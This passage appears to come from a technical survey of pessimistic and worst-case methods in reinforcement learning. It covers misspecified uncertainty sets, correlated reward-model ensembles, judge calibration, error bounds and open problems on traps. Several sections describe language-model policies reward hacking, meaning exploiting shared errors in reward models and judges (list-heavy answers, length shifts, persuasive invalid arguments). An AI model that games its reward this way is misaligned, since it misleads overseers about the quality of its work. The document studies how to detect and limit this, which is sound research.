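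Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, including the small number of settings and the single family of models. Their recommended maximum of $\beta = 1.082$ comes from fitting a curve with three free parameters to three points, and such a curve always fits almost perfectly. The underlying worry is still reasonable, because the Cal-QL paper reports a case where too much offline caution leads to worse choices online, and a similar effect is possible for reward hacking. But Sahoo and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it.

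### An experiment that could settle it

The first requirement is to vary offline and online caution separately. Testing five offline levels with three online levels, ten runs per combination, would take 150 runs. Sahoo and colleagues themselves recommend five to eight values of $\beta$ that span two orders of magnitude. The true reward should be in plain units, such as the share of correct answers, and not divided by a starting level. The paradox would be real if damage rose with offline caution at every fixed level of online caution.

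To measure how much caution reduces learning in general, the experiment would also have to account for all the information each learner uses. Every learner would start with the same records, and the experimenters would subtract a stated penalty from its true reward for each call to the mentor, each answer from a user and each human comparison. Otherwise, a learner could look efficient because someone else had done its exploring.

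The learners would face worlds where every mistake is reversible, worlds with traps that resemble accidents in the records, and worlds with traps that only the mentor knows about. Some worlds of each kind would have a flawed reward. The designers would have to fix the level of caution before they saw the test worlds, because choosing it afterwards by the true reward would hide how much harm a poorly chosen level does.

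For each learner, the experimenters would report the average reward after these deductions and the share of runs that ended in a trap. Caution is worthwhile if a pessimistic learner gets a higher average reward than an optimistic learner with a safeguard when both fall into traps equally often. To distinguish a trap rate of 1% from one of 2%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each learner needs about 2,300 runs, so comparing trap rates this low is practical only in fast simulators.

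The answer would hold only for the mixture of worlds in the test, since the two-door example shows that no learner can do well in all of them. The experimenters could repeat the comparison with different shares of trap worlds to find the share at which the pessimistic learner starts to do better than the optimistic one.

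## What happens when the truth lies outside the uncertainty set?

A worst-case calculation covers only the possibilities included in it. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem applies only if the true world is on the agent's list of candidate models, and Regan and Boutilier's planner requires the intended reward to lie inside its polytope. If the truth lies outside, a learner can plan against every candidate and still pick the worst action available.

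### A harm that every candidate leaves out

Suppose the doctor's program has three candidate reward functions, which weigh blood pressure, nausea and length of treatment differently. The new drug also damages the kidneys, but none of the three functions includes kidney damage.

| Reward function | Usual drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
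| Intended reward | 0.50 | −2.00 |

The worst-case score is 0.40 for the usual drug and 0.65 for the new one, so maximin picks the new drug. Minimax regret picks it too, because the new drug is better under every candidate. If three reward models had produced these scores, taking the minimum would give the same answer as maximin. A variance penalty of any strength would not change the choice, since the candidates disagree less about the new drug than about the usual one. But the truth lies outside the set, and each patient given the new drug loses 2.5 relative to the usual drug.

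More trials do not reveal the mistake, because blood pressure falls as predicted and the program's confidence increases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model.

### Reward models that share their errors

Taking the minimum of an ensemble of reward models helps only if at least one member gives a bad answer a low score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the members need to be. They pre-trained five copies of the language model T5 from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two models with different pre-training disagreed more than half the time.

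The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. In one test, they generated several summaries of a Reddit post with a language model and chose the one with the highest score averaged across the ensemble. They used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the language model's ordinary ones. The chosen summary won 90% of the time when the ensemble's members differed in pre-training, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used instead. Averaging usually did as well as any other rule, and taking the minimum did worse overall, so diversity among the members mattered more here than pessimism.

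Even the more diverse ensembles missed some errors in the reward. In the human comparisons for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After online training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that far from the training data, all the members of an ensemble may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so the ensemble can underestimate its uncertainty there.

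The evaluator can share these errors too. A separate language model that was not trained on the human comparisons detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model that was trained on them. This is a reason to be cautious about the more encouraging results of Coste and colleagues, who used a gold reward model both to label the training data and to evaluate the outcome.

Recent work measures how much the errors overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten language models acting as judges provide only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the effective number of judges,

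$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho},$$

where $J$ is the actual number and $\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. If $\rho$ is 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6, and no number of judges is worth more than five.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone are not enough to detect a shared error. If an answer's true quality were lower by some amount and every judge's error were higher by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same, and so would the disagreement between judges. The argument resembles the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues and applies to any rule for combining the scores.

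In a small test, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and their scores were used to choose one answer per problem. Perfect choices would have solved about 37% of the problems. Choosing by the mean score solved 10.0%. Choosing by the minimum score and choosing with an uncertainty penalty each solved 10.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence of quality, which may itself be unreliable. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in an outside measure looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two measures with independent errors would solve this, but Afrin and Shihab had only 80 pairs of answers and estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000.

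### Is the uncertainty calibrated during training?

A reward model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are in fact correct. Hahami and colleagues regard calibration as a precondition for their pessimistic formula, but most tests of calibration use a fixed set of answers. *RewardUQ* (2026), for example, compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty but does not test them during reinforcement learning.

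Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration during training. Their judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters, estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then used its estimates as the reward for training a much smaller language model. They withheld the correct answers from the judge and used them only to check its estimates.

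On ordinary problems the judge stayed fairly well calibrated. Its average estimate was 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout 100 training steps, and the smaller model improved about as much as one trained on the correct answers. On 1,758 problems that the smaller model mostly failed, the judge was overconfident. Its average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

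The overconfidence probably came from the harder problems rather than from reward hacking, since the share of wrong answers the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but that may not be enough for errors the judge cannot detect. On programming tasks, only 74% of the answers that the uncalibrated judge rated above 90% were correct. They attribute this to the judge reading the code without running it.

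This is encouraging but limited evidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, they ran each setting once, and the runs were short. A longer run might expose weaknesses that did not appear in 100 steps.

A judge can also be calibrated on average but overconfident about a particular kind of answer. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers an 80% chance of being correct, and 800 are. The other 200 all use the same persuasive but invalid argument. The judge is perfectly calibrated on this set, but a policy that learns to use the argument every time will receive a reward of 0.8 for answers that are always wrong. Developers would have to keep checking calibration against fresh labels as the policy changes.

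### How the loss grows with the error

Small errors in the reward weaken the guarantees only slightly. If the intended reward differs from some candidate by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, and the discount factor is $\gamma$, then any policy's values under the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The maximin policy's true value can therefore fall below its computed worst case by at most that amount, and the minimax-regret policy's true regret can exceed its computed maximum by at most twice that amount. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these bounds are 1 and 2, out of a maximum value of 100.

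If the learner never gets evidence about the error, it loses the same amount in every round. Suppose the only candidate reward function values two treatments at 0.51 and 0.50, while their true values are 0.46 and 0.55. Each value is off by only 0.05, but the learner picks the first treatment, which is worse, and loses 0.09 a round, or 90 over 1,000 rounds.

Errors in the model of the world can do more damage because they compound. If the best available model puts a probability of $\varepsilon$ on the wrong next states at every step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value can be wrong by up to

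$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 10 out of 100. A learner that would otherwise earn 1 at every step loses nearly as much, about 9, if it overlooks a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of falling into a trap where it earns nothing.

Optimisation also magnifies errors. Afrin and Shihab study a system that picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers, using the average of $J$ judges. If extreme errors are rare enough, the expected loss relative to the best of the $K$ answers is at most

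$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}, \qquad v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each judge's error. The bound is proportional to the size of the errors but grows slowly with the number of answers. With 32 answers, $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, it is about 5.3 for one judge, 3.2 for five and 2.4 for an unlimited number. It is also loose. In their simulations, the actual loss was never more than 12% of the bound. The bound may not hold for online training, where the policy can change the distribution of errors as it learns.

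None of these bounds is reassuring if the set leaves out a serious harm. In the kidney example, even the closest candidate is wrong by 2.65 about the new drug, so the guarantee for minimax regret allows a loss of up to 5.3.

### Widening the set

An obvious remedy is to add candidates in which the new drug has an unidentified harm of up to $c$. The drug's worst value becomes $0.65 - c$, so maximin switches to the usual drug once $c$ exceeds 0.25. Minimax regret switches once $c$ exceeds 0.35.

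But if the designers allow for the same unknown harm from both drugs, the worst values are $0.40 - c$ and $0.65 - c$, so maximin always picks the new drug, as does minimax regret. If rewards cannot fall below zero, a large enough $c$ brings both worst values to zero, and the drugs tie under maximin. In the extreme case, where the set contains every reward function between 0 and 1, every action has a worst value of 0 and a maximum regret of 1.

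Widening the set therefore helps only if the designers have some reason to trust one option more than another. For example, doctors may have prescribed the usual drug for decades and would probably have noticed kidney damage. Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on this kind of knowledge when it treats anything new as a possible catastrophe and defers to the mentor.

Imprecise hypotheses, such as Kosoy's, widen the set only for the parts of the world that are hard to predict. They can also limit the loss from a false hypothesis, because the learner can still expect to earn nearly as much as the best true hypothesis guarantees. For example, if "at least 0.6" is false, "at least 0.5" may still be true. Including weaker hypotheses at intervals of 0.1 would keep this kind of loss below about 0.1.

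This does not solve the kidney problem, because Kosoy's learner calculates its reward from the outcomes it observes. A hypothesis can allow for any pattern of kidney damage, but the learner will ignore the damage unless someone notices that kidneys matter and includes it in the reward function.

### Staying close to known behaviour

Limiting how far a program departs from familiar behaviour can reduce a harm that nobody has described. Suppose doctors currently give the new drug to 1% of patients, and the designers forbid the program to take any action more than ten times as often as the doctors do. The program can then give the drug to at most 10% of patients, so the average loss relative to the usual drug is at most 0.25 per patient instead of 2.5, even though no candidate reward accounts for kidney damage.

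Picking the best of $n$ sampled answers imposes a similar limit automatically. If the original model writes a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of a harmful answer among 32 samples is at most 0.32%, however inaccurate the reward model is. A limit on the average KL divergence is much weaker, because it can still allow a very rare answer to become certain. Eisenstein and colleagues found that online training moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ did and led to clear cases of reward hacking.

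The limit must also apply to behaviour relevant to the harm. The proof linking Miao and colleagues' distance penalty to pessimism assumes that the reward model's error is a weighted sum of the features in its compressed versions of the answers. Those features may not capture a harm that people overlooked when they compared answers.

These limits also restrict improvements. Even if the new drug were a cure, the program could give it to only 10% of patients. If doctors already gave a harmful drug to half their patients, a tenfold limit would let the program give it to everyone.

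### Stopping or asking in unfamiliar situations

A learner can notice some gaps in the set when it meets something new. Plaut gives the example of a robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty work surface and then finds a vase in the way. Its training leaves open whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. No worst-case rule can determine which is right, but the robot can recognise that the vase is unfamiliar and ask.

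A learner can decide when to ask for help even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated, as long as it is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Plaut and his co-authors tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that those fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, however capable they were. But the answers these models rated as more probable were still more likely to be correct, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models.

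Stopping can also work. In another study that Plaut describes, researchers told 12 language models to quit simulated tasks if they could not rule out harmful consequences. A language model rated safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. The average safety score rose by 0.40, and the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. The researchers did not compare this instruction with a general reminder to be safe, so the improvement may not have come from the option to quit.

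Detection is harder when the change is subtle. In the CoinRun experiments, for example, an ensemble did no better than asking at random. Disagreement may also be a poor way to choose which answers people should check. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing training examples by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs would not help in the kidney example if doctors already prescribed the drug to similar patients, because the inputs would be familiar and the program's estimated uncertainty would be low. Someone would have to measure kidney function to discover the harm.

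### Two open problems

The Alignment Project, a research programme of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes versions of these difficulties among its problems for researchers. In AISI's *Learning Theory*, one problem concerns rewards that depend on something the learner never observes directly, such as suffering or biodiversity. The learner sees only partial evidence and occasional human judgements. If it cannot identify the true reward $R^*$ exactly, AISI asks whether it can find lower and upper bounds,

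$$\underline{R} \le R^* \le \overline{R},$$

that are "tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions". It calls these bounds a conservative envelope, and lists the problem among "established subproblems".

The lower bound $\underline{R}$ must be valid for every action, but it needs to be reasonably tight for only one acceptable policy, because a maximin learner earns at least the highest value it can guarantee under $\underline{R}$. For example, if long experience shows that the usual drug is worth at least 0.4 and the lower bound for the new drug is −5, the learner picks the usual drug, even if the upper bound for the new drug is very high.

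Ensuring that the lower bound is valid is hard. If neither the observations nor the human judgements respond to kidney damage, a learner cannot distinguish a harmless drug from a harmful one. Its lower bound for the new drug has to come from an assumption about how bad an unobserved harm could be. Regan and Boutilier's sets of rewards are envelopes too, but users have to give correct bounds and the planner has to observe the state. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation bound guarantees an improvement without bounding each reward separately, but someone has to supply the correlation.

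AISI also suggests training two reward models on separate sets of features and testing whether a sudden divergence between their gradients gives early warning of reward hacking. In the kidney example, this could work only if one of the models used a feature that responds to kidney damage.

The other problem is to find an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time even when the world contains traps and lies outside the learner's hypothesis class. AISI lists this problem among its new questions, says it knows of no prior work on them, and proposes password-guessing games as the main test. In such a game, a wrong guess might lock the learner out permanently, and the correct password might not be among those the learner considers.

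The two difficulties are harder to handle together than separately. If the learner's model omits a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of falling into a trap, its chance of avoiding the trap for 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. However small the omitted chance, the learner will almost certainly fall in if it runs long enough. As in the two-door example, a solution will need outside help, a weaker benchmark or further assumptions about the world.

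Several existing results solve part of the problem. The 2025 algorithm by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues handles traps without a list of possible worlds, but it needs a mentor and an exact measure of similarity. Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses can leave much of the world undescribed, but their learner explores optimistically and their bound for decision processes assumes that each episode starts afresh. A learner could perhaps combine the two approaches by asking a mentor before it tests a hypothesis that might lead into a trap. To prove that this works, researchers would have to show that the learner can recognise such hypotheses even when its description of the trap is wrong.

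Plaut suggests that learners could also find out about traps from close calls. A driver who misses another car by a few inches has done no damage but now knows that the manoeuvre was dangerous. This evidence is hard to use in current theory, which assumes that similar situations carry similar risks, because a few inches can separate a harmless manoeuvre from a fatal one. Plaut also lists as future work a bound for settings with irreparable mistakes that would relate regret to how far the world departs from the learner's training.
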